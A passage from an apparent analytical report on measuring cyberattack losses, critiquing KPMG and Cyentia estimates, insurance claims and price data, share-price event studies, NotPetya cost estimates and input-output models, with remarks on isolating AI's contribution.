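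But multiplying £14.7 billion by 95 gives about £1.4 trillion, nearly half of UK GDP, which is absurd. Something else in the calculation must push the total up, most likely the way KPMG matched costs to attacks. Only 1,893 of Cyentia's 77,000 incidents, or 2.5%, have a publicly known loss, and KPMG applied the costs of those incidents to every British attack that cost more than £500. It chose £500 because few of Cyentia's losses are smaller, but two sets of losses can have the same minimum and very different averages. In DSIT's 2024 survey, the median cost of a firm's worst attack, among attacks with a bad outcome, was £500. Even among large firms it was only £970.

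As a result, firms with fewer than ten employees account for 73% of the total in the table and large firms for 6%, which is hard to believe when losses have a heavy tail. The average of £152,766 for the smallest firms comes from American firms with a turnover of up to £650,000, so an average attack would cost them at least 23% of a year's sales.

KPMG also raised Cyentia's averages by firm size. It used them to build a total for the United States, and built another from Cyentia's averages by sector. The first total was lower, so KPMG scaled the size averages up to make the two match. This raised the average for firms with a turnover of £0.65–6.5 million from £100,466 to £236,832, and the averages for the other size groups by the same factor of about 2.4. Without this scaling, the UK total would be about £6.2 billion. The original size averages seem the better basis for the estimate, because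 the sector averages pool firms of every size and KPMG applied them mostly to tiny ones.

So the geometric mean makes the total too low, while the mismatch and probably the scaling make it too high. KPMG's data isn't enough to tell which error is larger, and KPMG calls the total indicative only. The UK government's *Independent research on the economic impact of cyber attacks on the UK* (2025) presents the total with separate estimates for theft of intellectual property (£1–8.5 billion) and for fraud that follows data breaches (£755 million a year). It warns against adding these figures together because they were made with different methods.

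### Which incidents become public

Cyentia's data come from breach disclosures, company filings, court cases and freedom of information requests. These sources mostly cover costs that are easy to document, such as legal settlements and response costs, and often leave out indirect losses. Cyentia argues that the record is more complete for major incidents because they get more scrutiny. That is plausible, but it also means the average loss in the database is probably higher than the average across all victims.

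The choice of source can change the estimate of a typical loss by more than a factor of ten. In its 2025 study, Cyentia compared its main database with 2024 incidents that the company Feedly had gathered from media coverage. The median loss was $950,000 in the main database and $28.5 million in the media data. Journalists write about large losses, while the main database serves insurers, who also care about small ones.

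Disclosure laws can lower the median recorded loss and raise the number of recorded incidents without any change in crime. Cyentia found a growing cluster of small losses in its data, mostly from organisations that had accidentally exposed information. It suspects that new laws forced firms to report minor cases that would once have stayed private.

A database of victims also leaves out firms that had no incident, so the estimator has to choose a denominator to calculate a rate. In 2022, Cyentia calculated the rate in two ways. Dividing by the firms in its own database, all of which have had at least one known incident, gives an average of about 0.15 incidents per firm per year. Dividing by all registered American firms gives about 0.008, which is 18 times lower. The simulated yearly losses above use the higher rate, so they are too high for an ordinary firm unless unreported incidents make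 up the difference.

The incidents are not independent either. In 2020, a ransomware attack on one company, Blackbaud, led to incidents at over 800 other organisations. A model that draws incidents independently will simulate too few very bad years for an insurer or a country, because it almost never produces hundreds of incidents from one attack. This error will grow if AI lets one attacker target hundreds of firms in the same week.

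### What insurance claims add

Insurers check a firm's loss before paying a cyber insurance claim, which removes much of the guesswork and exaggeration that affect surveys. The *Annual Cyber Claims Study* (2025) from NetDiligence, a company that sells cyber risk services, covers 10,402 claims, compared with the 1,893 losses behind Cyentia's 2022 figures.

A claim is still not the same as a loss. Woods and colleagues write the payment on a loss x, under a policy with deductible D (the part that the victim bears) and limit L (the most that the insurer pays), as

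- 0 if x is less than D
- x − D if x is between D and D + L
- L if x is more than D + L

Suppose the deductible is £25,000 and the limit is £1 million. Three victims lose £20,000, £100,000 and £5 million. The insurer pays nothing, £75,000 and £1 million, so its files show £1.075 million of the £5.12 million the victims lost.

An estimator who knows D and L can correct for some of this when fitting a severity curve. If S(x) is the probability that a loss exceeds x and f(x) is the curve's density, a payment below the limit contributes f(x) ÷ S(D) to the likelihood, where x is the payment plus the deductible. A payment at the limit contributes S(D + L) ÷ S(D), because the loss could be D + L or anything larger. Even with this correction, the estimator can't tell from the payments how many victims lost less than the deductible, or how far the largest losses went beyond the limit.

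Changes in insurance terms can also look like changes in crime. Guy Carpenter's *Behind the Firewall* (2024), a report by a reinsurance broker, describes underwriters as increasingly likely to raise deductibles and to set lower limits for particular kinds of loss. If the deductible in the example rose to £100,000, the second victim's claim would disappear. New cover, by contrast, adds claims. Insurers in California added ransomware cover to their policies over time, so a rise in ransomware claims would partly result from more policies covering them.

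Insured firms also differ from others. Some buy cover because they expect to need it, which raises the rate of incidents among insured firms. Insurers may also turn away firms with poor security or charge them more, which would lower it. Claims files are therefore better for estimating the cost of an attack on an insured firm than for estimating how many firms suffer one.

Claims also arrive late, and small ones may be excluded from the averages. NetDiligence collected 4,108 new claims for its 2025 study, of which only 1,691 were for incidents in 2024. Its financial analysis excluded claims below $1,000, which removed about 12% of the total and must raise the average.

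KPMG found that its averages were generally higher than the figures in reports based on insurance claims, such as NetDiligence's. The match was closer for schools, where KPMG found its modelled average of £98,343 to be in line with the costs of a Department for Education scheme that covers state schools in England against such losses. The underlying data are confidential, so outsiders can't tell which kind of average the comparison used.

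### Reading losses from insurance prices

Insurers keep most claims files private, but American insurers must file their price formulas with state regulators. Woods and colleagues collected formulas from 26 insurers in California and used them to work out what losses the insurers seemed to expect, with a retailer with $50 million in revenue as their example.

The method works because each insurer sells the same cover with different deductibles and limits. In one of the price lists, cover of $1 million with a $25,000 deductible costs the retailer $4,964 a year. Raising the limit to $2 million costs another $655. If the price equals the expected payment, the insurer expects to pay $655 a year for the part of a loss between about $1 million and $2 million. That puts the yearly chance of a loss above roughly $1.5 million at about 0.07%. Raising the deductible from $25,000 to $50,000 saves $314,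 which by the same reasoning implies a yearly chance of a little over 1% for a loss above some amount between $25,000 and $50,000.

Woods and colleagues did this for 6,828 prices. For each insurer, a search algorithm adjusted the parameters of a loss distribution until the expected payments came as close as possible to the prices. They tried six distributions. The gamma, whose tail is thinner than a lognormal's, fitted best for 16 of the 26 insurers, with an average error of 22% across all of them. The lognormal was best for five and the Pareto for one.

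They then averaged the best distribution from each insurer and got an expected liability loss of $428,000 a year for the retailer. This figure is not credible. The average price of such cover was $7,211, a gap that needs explaining even though the cover has a limit. Over half of the $428,000 comes from one insurer's fitted curve, which gives the retailer a 0.11% chance each year of losing between $1 billion and $10 billion. A firm with $50 million in revenue can hardly lose that much. The gamma curves alone give about $51,000. Woods and colleagues point out that one price list more than doubled the result, and that prices provide no information about losses above the highest limit on sale. Every Pareto distribution they fitted has α below 0.5 and therefore an infinite mean. The prices could not rule this out because the limits cap every payment.

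A price also covers more than expected losses. Woods and colleagues write it as the expected payment times λ, here a loading factor for the insurer's running costs and profit. They set λ to 1, which makes their loss estimates too high. If an insurer expects to pay out 60% of its premiums, the expected payment is 40% lower than their estimate. Insurers also charge for the capital they need in case many clients have losses at once. But they may set prices too low for a while to win customers or gather claims data. One insurer cut its price by more than 40% after nine years, and it is unclear from the price alone whether it expected fewer losses or faced more competition.

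Prices are still useful for comparing types of loss at one insurer, because much of the loading probably cancels out. Business interruption cover cost about 36% as much as liability cover, which suggests that insurers expected the covered losses to be in about the same proportion.

### AI in insurance data

NetDiligence sorts claims by causes such as phishing, wire transfer fraud and staff mistakes, without separating out attacks that used AI. If a clerk pays a fraudster after a call with a cloned voice, the claim would presumably count as wire transfer fraud, so totals by cause don't show AI's share.

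The wording of policies could make AI's share of losses easier or harder to estimate. If insurers exclude losses that involve AI, those losses will not appear in the claims record, though victims will still bear them, and the damage from AI will look smaller than it is. Separate cover for AI losses would make the share easier to estimate, because the insurer would have to establish that AI was involved before paying. That is better evidence than a victim's impression in a complaint to the FBI. The price of such cover, as a fraction of the price of an ordinary policy, would also give a rough measure of how much insurers expect AI to add to losses, but an estimator would first have to check that the ordinary policy does not already cover the same losses.

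### Old records and a changing threat

Past records are most useful as a baseline for losses without AI. Cyentia's 2022 dataset ends in 2021, before ChatGPT's release made capable chatbots widely available. Its 2025 dataset is more recent but includes two years in which attackers could use such tools.

Even the trend before AI is uncertain. In 2022, Cyentia found no statistically significant trend in the median loss over two decades. In 2025, using an updated version of the same database, it reported that the median had risen 15-fold since 2008, to $2.9 million. The 2025 study's own figures also conflict, since the losses it recorded for 2024 have a median of $950,000. Attributing a recent rise in losses to AI requires knowing how fast losses were already rising, which these records do not establish.

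The number of incidents is easier to track than their cost. Cyentia's database gains about 3,000 incidents a quarter. If they were independent, chance would move that number by only about 2%, so a 10% rise would stand out. For lognormal losses with σ = 2.5, however, the standard deviation is about 23 times the mean, so the average of a sample of 1,893 losses has a standard error of about half the mean. AI could raise the average loss by 50% without the increase being detectable in ten years of records.

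The most recent data are the least complete. Cyentia's count seemed to fall sharply in the last quarter of 2024, but Feedly's media data included over 3,500 incidents in that quarter, so the fall was due to a delay in reporting. Early estimates of AI's effect in the latest quarter are therefore likely to count too few incidents.

A fitted model can still show how much a given change would matter. For the firm with one incident every ten years, a median loss of £100,000 and σ = 2.5, if AI raised the number of incidents by 50%, the expected yearly loss would rise by 50%, and the loss exceeded once in 100 years would rise from £2.5 million to £4.3 million. If AI instead widened the spread of losses from σ = 2.5 to 2.7, for example by helping attackers reach more valuable targets, the expected yearly loss would rise by 68%. The median loss would not change, so an estimator who watched only typical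 incidents would miss the increase.

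## Event studies of affected firms

An event study compares a listed company's daily share price or quarterly accounts around an incident with what the estimator would have expected without the incident. It is useful for estimating the losses of very large companies, because surveys include too few of them and insurers' files record losses only up to the policy limit.

### From a share price to a loss

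A share price reflects what investors expect a firm to earn in future. A fall on news of an attack is therefore investors' estimate of everything the attack will cost the firm, including lost customers and fines that nobody can add up yet. Other news moves the price too, so the estimator first predicts each day's return, which is the percentage change in the price. The usual formula is the market model:

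expected return = α + β × return on the whole market

Here β measures how strongly the share moves with the market. The estimator fits α and β to, say, a year of daily returns that ends before the incident. For each day of a short window around the news,

abnormal return = actual return − expected return

The estimated change in value is the sum of the firm's abnormal returns over the window, multiplied by its market value beforehand. Suppose a firm worth $50 billion announces an attack, and its α is 0 and its β is 1.2.

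| Day | Market | Expected return | Actual return | Abnormal return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Announcement | −0.5% | −0.6% | −1.2% | −0.6% |
| Next day | +1.0% | +1.2% | +0.9% | −0.3% |
| Day after | 0.0% | 0.0% | +0.1% | +0.1% |

The abnormal returns add up to −0.8%, so the estimated loss is $400 million. The share price fell by only about 0.2% because the market rose.

For a single firm, this estimate is almost useless. If abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 1.5% on an ordinary day, the standard deviation over three days is 1.5% × √3 = 2.6%, and the 95% interval is ±5.1% (1.96 × 2.6%). For this firm that is ±$2.5 billion around an estimate of $400 million. Averaging many events reduces the noise. With 100 such firms, the standard error is 2.6% ÷ √100 = 0.26%, and an average fall of 0.8% is about three standard errors from zero. With fewer than about 40 firms, a fall of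 that size would not be statistically significant.

One firm's share price is informative only when the fall is enormous. *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018), by the US president's Council of Economic Advisers, reports that Equifax had an abnormal return of −41% in the seven trading days after it announced its 2017 breach. The t-statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error) was −15.8, and anything beyond about ±2 counts as significant. SolarWorld, a German solar company, fell by 35% after US prosecutors charged Chinese nationals with hacking it, but its t-statistic was only −1.9, presumably because its shares were volatile.

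News can also leak before the announcement, in which case part of the fall happens before the window opens. Starting the window earlier captures more of the fall but adds noise. With the same daily noise, a window of 21 trading days has a 95% interval of ±13.5%.

### What attacks cost shareholders

The Council of Economic Advisers searched the headlines of a Thomson Reuters news feed from January 2000 to January 2017 and found 290 attacks and breaches at 186 firms. It dropped any event within seven days of a quarterly earnings announcement, since the earnings would also have moved the price. It then subtracted the market's return from each firm's return, which is the same as setting α to 0 and β to 1.

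On average, firms lost 0.8% of their market value in the week after the news, with a t-statistic of −2.35. The mean loss was $498 million and the median was $15 million. Some of the gap between them reflects a heavy tail, but much of it is probably noise. The t-statistic implies the abnormal returns had a standard deviation of about 5.8%, or $700 million for the median firm, worth $12 billion. With noise that large and a median loss of $15 million, nearly half the firms must have gained value after the news.

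The Council also broke the results down by type of attack. Firms lost an average of 6.3% after theft of intellectual property, but the sample included only five such events. They lost an average of 0.6% after the 35 data breaches.

The Council then scaled the average fall up to the whole US economy for 2016.

| Step | Low estimate | High estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly chance that a listed firm suffers an attack | 13.85% | 26.78% |
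| Average fall in market value | 1.01% | 1.01% |
| Value of all listed firms | $26.6 trillion | $26.6 trillion |
| Listed victims' losses | $37 billion | $72 billion |
| After adding linked firms, private firms, government and individuals | $57 billion | $109 billion |

The 1.01% is the average fall from 2014 onwards. The average for 2000 to 2013 was 0.53% and not statistically significant, and the Council thinks investors had since learned to react faster. Using only the later period raises the estimated losses of listed firms by about a quarter compared with using the full-sample average of 0.8%. The 95% interval for the 1.01% is about 0.4% to 1.6%, which gives a range of $16 billion to $59 billion around the $37 billion estimate.

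The high estimate depends heavily on one episode. Hackers once attacked 34 firms at the same time as Google, and only one of them reported it publicly. The Council therefore multiplied the 34 incidents that Thomson Reuters reported in 2016 by 34 to get 1,156. This method, like scaling up complaints to the FBI, assumes that hidden incidents cost as much as reported ones. The Council points out that attacks that reach the news are probably worse than average.

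This is hard to correct for because firms have some choice over what to disclose and when. Uber hid a 2016 breach for about a year. The Council uses the term "dark cyber debt" for the fall in value that such firms will face when the news comes out, and an event study can't detect it until then.

Kamiya, Kang and colleagues' *Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks* (2021), a large peer-reviewed study, found that firms' losses depend on the type of data stolen. A working-paper version, *What is the Impact of Successful Cyberattacks on Target Firms?* (2018), covers breaches by outside hackers from 2005 to 2014. Firms lost an average of 0.76% of their market value over three days, or $439 million. When hackers took financial information, such as card or social security numbers, the average loss was 1.12%, or $607 million. Other breaches had no significant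 effect, so the overall average describes neither group well.

Kamiya and colleagues also found that when hackers took financial information, shareholders lost much more than the attack's out-of-pocket costs. The retailer Target lost about $890 million of market value on the day it announced its 2013 breach, but later reported $292 million in expenses from it. The researchers think investors, customers and competitors learn from a successful attack that cyber risk is higher than they had believed.

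If an attack reveals weak security that investors did not know about, part of the fall in the firm's share price reflects that existing problem rather than damage from the attack. Investors may also mark the firm down because they now expect more attacks on it. An estimator who adds up such falls year after year will count a later attack twice if the price falls once when investors start to expect it and again when it happens.

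### NotPetya and difference-in-differences

Accounts record profits that firms actually made, so they avoid the problem of investors' guesses. But an estimator still needs to know what the profits would have been without the attack. Difference-in-differences estimates this from similar firms that the attack did not affect:

effect = (affected firms after − affected firms before) − (similar firms after − similar firms before)

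If profits fall from 6.0% to 4.5% of assets at affected firms and from 6.0% to 5.8% at similar unaffected firms, the estimated effect is −1.5 − (−0.2) = −1.3 percentage points. The method assumes that without the attack, the ratio of profits to assets would have changed by the same amount in both groups.

*Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) applied this method to NotPetya, malware that Russian military intelligence released in June 2017. NotPetya targeted Ukraine and spread through tax software that firms there had to use, but it reached multinationals through their Ukrainian subsidiaries. It looked like ransomware, but its makers kept no record of the codes that would unlock the files.

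Crosignani and colleagues found eight listed firms outside Ukraine and Russia that were hit by NotPetya and reported what it cost them. The drug company Merck reported $670 million, FedEx $400 million, the shipping company Maersk $300 million, and the other five a combined $447 million, for a total of $1.8 billion. These figures mix repair bills with lost revenue, so they overstate the lost profit. The skincare company Beiersdorf's $43 million seems to be largely sales delayed by a quarter.

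They then compared 233 customers and 320 suppliers of these eight firms with other firms in the same country, industry and size group from 2014 to 2018. They measured each firm's profits before interest and tax as a share of its assets. For example, a medical equipment maker that shipped with Maersk would be an affected customer, and a similar one that used another shipping line would be in the comparison group. The intervals below come from their coefficients and standard errors.

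| Group | Effect on profit, in percentage points of assets | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All customers | −1.3 | −2.5 to −0.1 |
| Customers with 1–4 suppliers in the hit firm's industry | −2.9 | −5.3 to −0.5 |
| Customers with 5 or more | +0.2 | −1.6 to +2.0 |
| Suppliers | −0.5 | −1.3 to +0.3 |

Customers with few alternative suppliers did worst, as one would expect if missing deliveries caused the loss. The effect on suppliers is not significant, but the confidence interval includes a loss as large as the estimate for customers, so this is not evidence that suppliers lost nothing. Input-output models often assume large losses for suppliers.

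One strength of the research design is that, apart from the attack, there is no obvious reason why having a supplier with an office in Ukraine would lower a firm's profits. The two groups also had similar trends before the attack, and five different ways of choosing the comparison group gave effects between −1.0 and −1.5 points.

### The $7.3 billion at customers

From the 1.3-point fall, Crosignani and colleagues estimate that customers lost $7.3 billion in profit, four times as much as the eight firms lost. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a GovAI study, Halstead and Righetti (2026) describe the $7.3 billion as revenue in the main text and as profit in an appendix. If the customers had the boiler factory's cost structure, $7.3 billion of lost revenue would mean only $2.9 billion of lost profit.

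The conversion from percentage points to dollars is doubtful. In a footnote, Crosignani and colleagues say that they combined the coefficient with the number of customers, their average assets and their ratio of profit to assets. They probably multiplied these together, since the product is $7.3 billion. That is 1.3% of the customers' profits, which were about $560 billion a year, but the coefficient is a fall in profit equal to 1.3% of assets. The customers had about $9.1 trillion in assets, so the coefficient, taken literally, implies a loss of $118 billion a year.

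That figure is not believable either. The regression gives every firm equal weight, but the largest quarter of customers held about 81% of the assets, and they probably had more alternative suppliers and lost a smaller share. Applying the literal coefficient to only the smaller half gives $4.3 billion. Crosignani and colleagues call their $7.3 billion estimate conservative, and it may well be, but their results don't determine the total to within a factor of ten. Even with their own conversion, the 95% interval runs from about $0.7 billion to $14 billion.

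Rivals' gains are a further problem. Suppose that a affected firms each lose an amount L, and that all of it goes to c similar firms in the comparison group. Each of those firms gains L × a ÷ c, so the method gives

L × (1 + a ÷ c)

which is more than the affected firms lost. Among the smallest customers, the comparison group was nearly 200 times as large as the affected group, so the error would be negligible. Among the largest it was only 2.7 times as large, and the estimate could be up to 37% too high. Even the correct L is a private loss, and society would lose much less if rivals made the missing sales.

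Other errors make the estimate too low. NotPetya probably hit some private firms that never reported it, and their customers may be in the comparison group. Crosignani and colleagues think this is unlikely, and point out that it would only lower their estimate. Their total also leaves out governments, hospitals and all of Ukraine, which had about 75% of the infections.

### Four totals for NotPetya

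The $1.8 billion and the $7.3 billion add up to $9.1 billion, close to the best-known estimate of $10 billion. That estimate came from Tom Bossert, a White House adviser at the time of the attack. Halstead and Righetti found no published calculations behind his figure and made two cross-checks.

| Total | Basis | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $2.6 billion | Ukraine's loss per infected computer, scaled up by other countries' income per person | Starts from a minister's unverified claim |
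| $9.1 billion | Eight firms' reported costs plus their customers' lost profits | Conversion to dollars, and no losses in Ukraine |
| $10 billion | White House official | No published workings |
| $17 billion | The $9.1 billion total, extended to Ukraine | Inherits the problems of the $9.1 billion |

The lowest estimate starts with the Ukrainian finance minister's claim that NotPetya cost 0.5% of GDP, or about $560 million. With 500,000 infections, that is $1,100 per computer. The estimate then scales this figure by each country's GDP per person, so an infection in Germany, where GDP per person was 17 times Ukraine's, counts as 17 times as costly. The head of Ukraine's cyber police described calculations like the minister's as "rather arbitrary".

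Halstead and Righetti conclude that the damage was on the order of $10 billion, and use that as the starting point for estimating what worse versions of the worm would have cost. The agreement between the totals is weaker support for that figure than it looks. The $17 billion estimate builds on the $9.1 billion one, and inflation probably explains some of the gap between them, since $9.1 billion in 2017 is about $12.4 billion in 2026 dollars. Nobody can check the $10 billion estimate. That leaves estimates from two separate methods, which differ by a factor of 3.5 before adjusting for inflation. The evidence seems to support saying that NotPetya cost billions of dollars, but not a much more precise figure.

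### Accounts after 338 incidents

NotPetya was an extreme case, and studies of share prices after more ordinary attacks disagree with each other. In *How do cyber attacks impact corporate balance sheets and income statements?*, Mutallimov, Etgar Itzhaki and Moore (2026) cite some studies that found falls of 15–18% over a year, some that found no effect, and some that found gains. They suspect that investors' moods explain part of the disagreement, and followed firms' quarterly accounts instead.

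One study matched the victims of 338 incidents at US listed firms from 2014 to 2025 with firms of similar size and profitability in the same industry. It used difference-in-differences to estimate the effect in each quarter, from four quarters before the incident to four quarters after. Victims' selling, general and administrative costs, which include most office salaries and legal fees, were 7.1% higher two quarters after the incident. For a firm that normally spends $500 million a quarter on these, that is $35 million, with a 95% interval of about $7 million to $64 million. The effects from the quarter of the incident to the fourth quarter afterwards add up to about $137 million, though the first and last of these five are only weakly significant.

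This is a better guide to what a victim spends than a three-day change in share price, but not all of the spending is damage. Some of it buys better security, which is a defence cost. The matched firms may also have raised their own security spending after hearing of the attack, which would make the estimate too low.

Three quarters after a data breach, firms' liabilities were about 13% higher, but their operating income did not show a lasting fall. After a ransomware attack, liabilities hardly changed, but operating income fell significantly in the third and fourth quarters. This difference could explain some of the disagreement among earlier studies, which often pooled the two types of incident.

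The higher liabilities are not a loss in themselves, because a firm that borrows $100 million and keeps the cash is no poorer. The fall in operating income is a loss, but the study gives no usable amount for it. Mutallimov and colleagues transformed income with the inverse hyperbolic sine, a function similar to a logarithm that also works for negative values. Their coefficient for ransomware in the third quarter is −5.1, which cannot be read as a percentage change. If the accounts are in dollars, a firm that goes from a profit of $10 million to a loss of $10 million moves by about −34 on this scale. An average of −5.1 could arise if about 15% of victims did that and the rest were unaffected, but many other patterns with very different total losses would give the same average.

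Mutallimov and colleagues tested many accounting measures over five quarters each, so a few results will be significant by chance. The late fall in income after ransomware is more convincing because it appears in two measures of profit. It also fits a study of operational losses that they cite, which found an average of 184 days between discovering an incident and recording the loss in the accounts. An estimate based on a firm's accounts for the first quarter after an AI-enabled attack would therefore probably be too low.

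### Shareholders' losses and everyone else's

The Council of Economic Advisers, with good reason, calls the share-price method the least subjective way to estimate what an incident costs a listed firm. Investors have money at stake, careless survey answers cannot inflate the figure, and the price reflects costs that are never invoiced, such as a damaged reputation. Critics' best evidence is that share prices often recover within weeks, but this is not decisive because, as the Council points out, many of the studies showing it had no proper comparison group, so later good news could explain the recovery.

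These replies justify using the method only to measure private loss, and other parties' losses can be larger. In 2014, hackers stole the details of 56 million payment cards from Home Depot. Home Depot reported losses of roughly $300 million, while a trade association for credit unions put the cost to card issuers at $8 per card, or about $440 million. Home Depot's share price would reflect the issuers' costs only to the extent that investors expected the company to repay them.

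Other firms' share prices can help to fill this gap, but they are hard to interpret. After the Equifax breach, shares in its rivals TransUnion and Experian fell by an abnormal 18% in seven trading days, and shares in cybersecurity firms rose. The rivals' shares probably fell partly because customers froze their credit files at all three agencies, and partly because investors feared regulation. A new rule could cost the agencies money while protecting their customers, so the shareholders' loss may be partly a transfer to those customers.

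None of these estimates isolates AI's contribution. Comparing share price falls after AI-enabled attacks with those after other attacks could do so in principle, but it would take many events. If AI made the average fall 1.2% instead of 0.8%, then with the three-day noise from the earlier example, each group would need about 325 events for the difference to be statistically significant. The Council found only 290 events in 17 years of news.

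### The share price of an AI developer

When an attacker uses a company's AI model, or one of the company's agents fails, the fall in the developer's share price reflects what investors expect the developer to lose through lawsuits, new rules and lost customers. It is not an estimate of the damage, because it could leave out nearly all of the victims' losses while liability for AI remains unsettled.

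The noise is also worse for the largest developers. For a company worth $3 trillion, the 95% interval over three days is about ±$150 billion with the same daily noise. An incident that caused $1 billion in damage, the threshold in California's and New York's laws, would cost the company 0.03% of its value even if it paid for everything, which no event study could detect. Developers without listed shares have no daily price to study.

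The developer's share price could even rise, because an attack that shows how capable a model is might persuade investors that it will sell well. If investors expect stricter rules for the whole industry, rivals' share prices will fall too, and an estimator who uses other AI companies as the benchmark will subtract the effect they are trying to measure.

A large fall in a smaller listed developer's share price could still indicate how much of the damage investors expect it to pay for. Suppose victims lose $20 billion and a developer worth $50 billion has an abnormal return of -10%, a loss of $5 billion. Investors then seem to expect the developer to bear at most about a quarter of the damage, and probably less, because some of the $5 billion will reflect lost business. The $20 billion has to come from a separate estimate of the victims' losses.

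## Input-output models of supplier and customer losses

Accounts and share prices show losses only at firms that publish them, and the estimator also has to know which firms traded with the victim. Input-output tables record what each sector of an economy buys from every other sector, so the estimator can use them without a list of the victim's trading partners. The tables cover the whole economy but lack detail about particular firms.

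### The Leontief model

The basic model, which the economist Wassily Leontief published in 1941, starts from the fact that a sector sells its output either to other firms as inputs or to final users such as households and governments. Take an economy with two sectors and no imports. Let x₁ and x₂ be the sectors' total sales, f₁ and f₂ their sales to final users, and a₁₂ the amount of sector 1's product that sector 2 needs to make £1 of its own. Then

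x₁ = a₁₁x₁ + a₁₂x₂ + f₁

x₂ = a₂₁x₁ + a₂₂x₂ + f₂

In matrix form this is x = Ax + f. Subtracting Ax from both sides gives (I − A)x = f, where I is the identity matrix, and so

x = (I − A)⁻¹f

Suppose A = [[0.2, 0.3], [0.1, 0.2]]. Each column is a recipe. To make £1 of output, sector 1 uses 20p of its own product and 10p of sector 2's, while sector 2 uses 30p of sector 1's product and 20p of its own. Then I − A = [[0.8, −0.3], [−0.1, 0.8]], its determinant is 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.61, and

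(I − A)⁻¹ = [[1.311, 0.492], [0.164, 1.311]]

If final users buy £100 million less from sector 1, the first column shows that sector 1's output falls by £131.1 million and sector 2's by £16.4 million, a total of £147.5 million. Adding up the lost output at each step of the supply chain gives the same total. Sector 1 makes £100 million less for final users, so it buys £30 million less in inputs. The makers of those inputs then buy £11 million less, their suppliers buy £4.1 million less, and so on.

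As with the boiler factory, the economy's loss is the lost value added. Sector 1 spends 30p of each pound of output on inputs, leaving 70p of value added, while sector 2 adds 50p per pound. The lost value added is therefore 0.7 × £131.1 million + 0.5 × £16.4 million, or £100 million. Using the £147.5 million of gross output instead overstates the loss by nearly half.

The fall in value added equals the fall in final demand for any recipes, as long as there are no imports. The row of value-added shares is v = i(I − A), where i is a row of ones, so total value added is vx = i(I − A)(I − A)⁻¹f = i f, the sum of final sales. Oosterhaven (2025), in *On Math versus Econ in Input-Output Models*, presents a general version of this equation as the ultimate equation of the demand-driven model. With imports, part of the loss falls abroad. If 10p of sector 1's 70p went on foreign parts, domestic value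 added would fall by only £86.9 million.

Published multipliers for suppliers' losses can be checked quickly, because a multiplier can never exceed 1 divided by the share of the sector's sales that is its own value added. The first £100 million of lost sales contains £70 million of sector 1's own value added, and the total value added lost, including suppliers', is £100 million, so the multiplier is 1.43.

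### Entering a cyber outage

Yacov Haimes and Joost Santos adapted the model to disruptions by measuring how far each sector falls short of normal. Santos (2006), in *Inoperability input‐output modeling of disruptions to interdependent economic systems*, defines this shortfall, called inoperability, as the percentage of production affected relative to the desired level. The model is

q = A*q + c*

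where q is each sector's lost output divided by its normal output, c* is the fall in final demand divided by normal output, and each entry of A* is a_ij multiplied by sector j's normal output and divided by sector i's.

Suppose the two sectors normally make £1,000 million and £500 million a month. Then A* = [[0.2, 0.15], [0.2, 0.2]]. A £100 million fall in demand for sector 1 is c* = (10%, 0), which gives q = (13.1%, 3.3%). Multiplying by normal output gives £131.1 million and £16.4 million again. *Reflections on the Inoperability Input–Output Model* (Dietzenbacher and Miller, 2015) therefore calls the inoperability model a straightforward, though potentially very relevant, application of the standard model.

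For a cyberattack, the estimator usually wants a version that runs through time:

q(t+1) = q(t) + K[A*q(t) + c*(t) − q(t)]

Here K contains a recovery speed for each sector. The estimator chooses how much capacity the attack removes on the first day and how long recovery takes. Suppose a sector starts 40% below normal, and its shortfall shrinks by a constant percentage each day until output is 1% below normal after 14 days. Ignoring knock-on effects, the sector loses about 1.5 days of output. If recovery takes 28 days, it loses 3 days of output, and if it starts only 20% below normal and recovers in 14 days, it loses 0.9 days.

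These two inputs are hard to know for an attack that has not happened. *Economic impact assessment of Critical Infrastructure failure in the EU* (Jonkeren, Ward and colleagues, 2012) used a real event, the Italian power cut of 2003, and combined the inoperability model with a systems engineering model. In *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks*, Eling describes how he and two colleagues applied the dynamic version of the inoperability model to six hypothetical attacks on the United States.

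| Scenario | Estimated loss, $ billion |
| --- | --- |
| Extortion of industrial control systems | 11.6–34.8 |
| Failure of a major cloud provider | 0.54–1.26 |
| Hospitals lose records and scheduling | 6.2–62.1 |
| City government systems disabled | 23.3 |
| Internet backbone impaired for about a week | 1.5 |
| Several critical sectors hit at once | 24.2–47.1 |

The largest figure is 0.3% of US GDP, and Eling concludes that insurers could bear losses of this size. He attributes the tenfold range for hospitals to assumptions about recovery time and lost capacity. But recovery takes two to three weeks in that scenario, and the extra week would raise the loss by only about half, so most of the range probably comes from the assumed loss of capacity.

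### Supply shocks in a demand model

A cyberattack stops a firm from producing, but a Leontief model can only represent customers who stop buying. Oosterhaven (2017), in *On the limited usability of the inoperability IO model*, considers this mismatch fundamental, and it causes both overestimates and underestimates of losses.

The overestimates come from treating lost capacity as lost demand. Suppose an attack stops 10% of sector 1's production for a month, and the estimator enters this as c* = 10%. The model then puts sector 1's shortfall at 13.1%, because it adds the fall in orders from other firms to an outage that already includes it. The correct entry is 7.6%, which gives lost value added of £76 million instead of £100 million. If an attack halves the capacity of both sectors and the estimator enters 50% for each, the model gives shortfalls of 78% and 82%. For complete destruction, it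 gives shortfalls of more than 150%, which is impossible. Some sectors, such as mining, sell almost nothing to final users, so no possible fall in final demand would reproduce a large outage.

Fixing the affected sector's output and solving for the others avoids this problem. Dietzenbacher and Miller propose a mixed version of this kind as one of two alternatives. But it still leaves out losses to customers, because in the equation for q a sector's shortfall depends on the shortfalls of the sectors that buy from it, so losses spread only to suppliers. Eling describes a telecommunications failure that spreads to shops, payments and healthcare. These are customers of telecommunications, so the model cannot produce that spread unless his version differs from the usual one. This may be why the estimated loss from a week of trouble on the internet backbone is only $1.5 billion, or about 0.4% of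 a week's US GDP.

Losses at customers can be much larger than losses at suppliers if nothing can replace the missing input. In the two-sector economy, sector 1 makes £100 million less and uses £20 million less of its own product, so other buyers are £80 million short. If households still get all they want, sector 2 bears the whole shortage. Sector 2 needs 30p of sector 1's product per pound of output, so its output falls by £80 million ÷ 0.3 ≈ £267 million.

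| How the estimator treats the outage | Lost gross output, £ million | Lost value added, £ million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As a £100m fall in final demand | 147.5 | 100 |
| As a £100m fall in sector 1's output, with final users going short | 112.5 | 76 |
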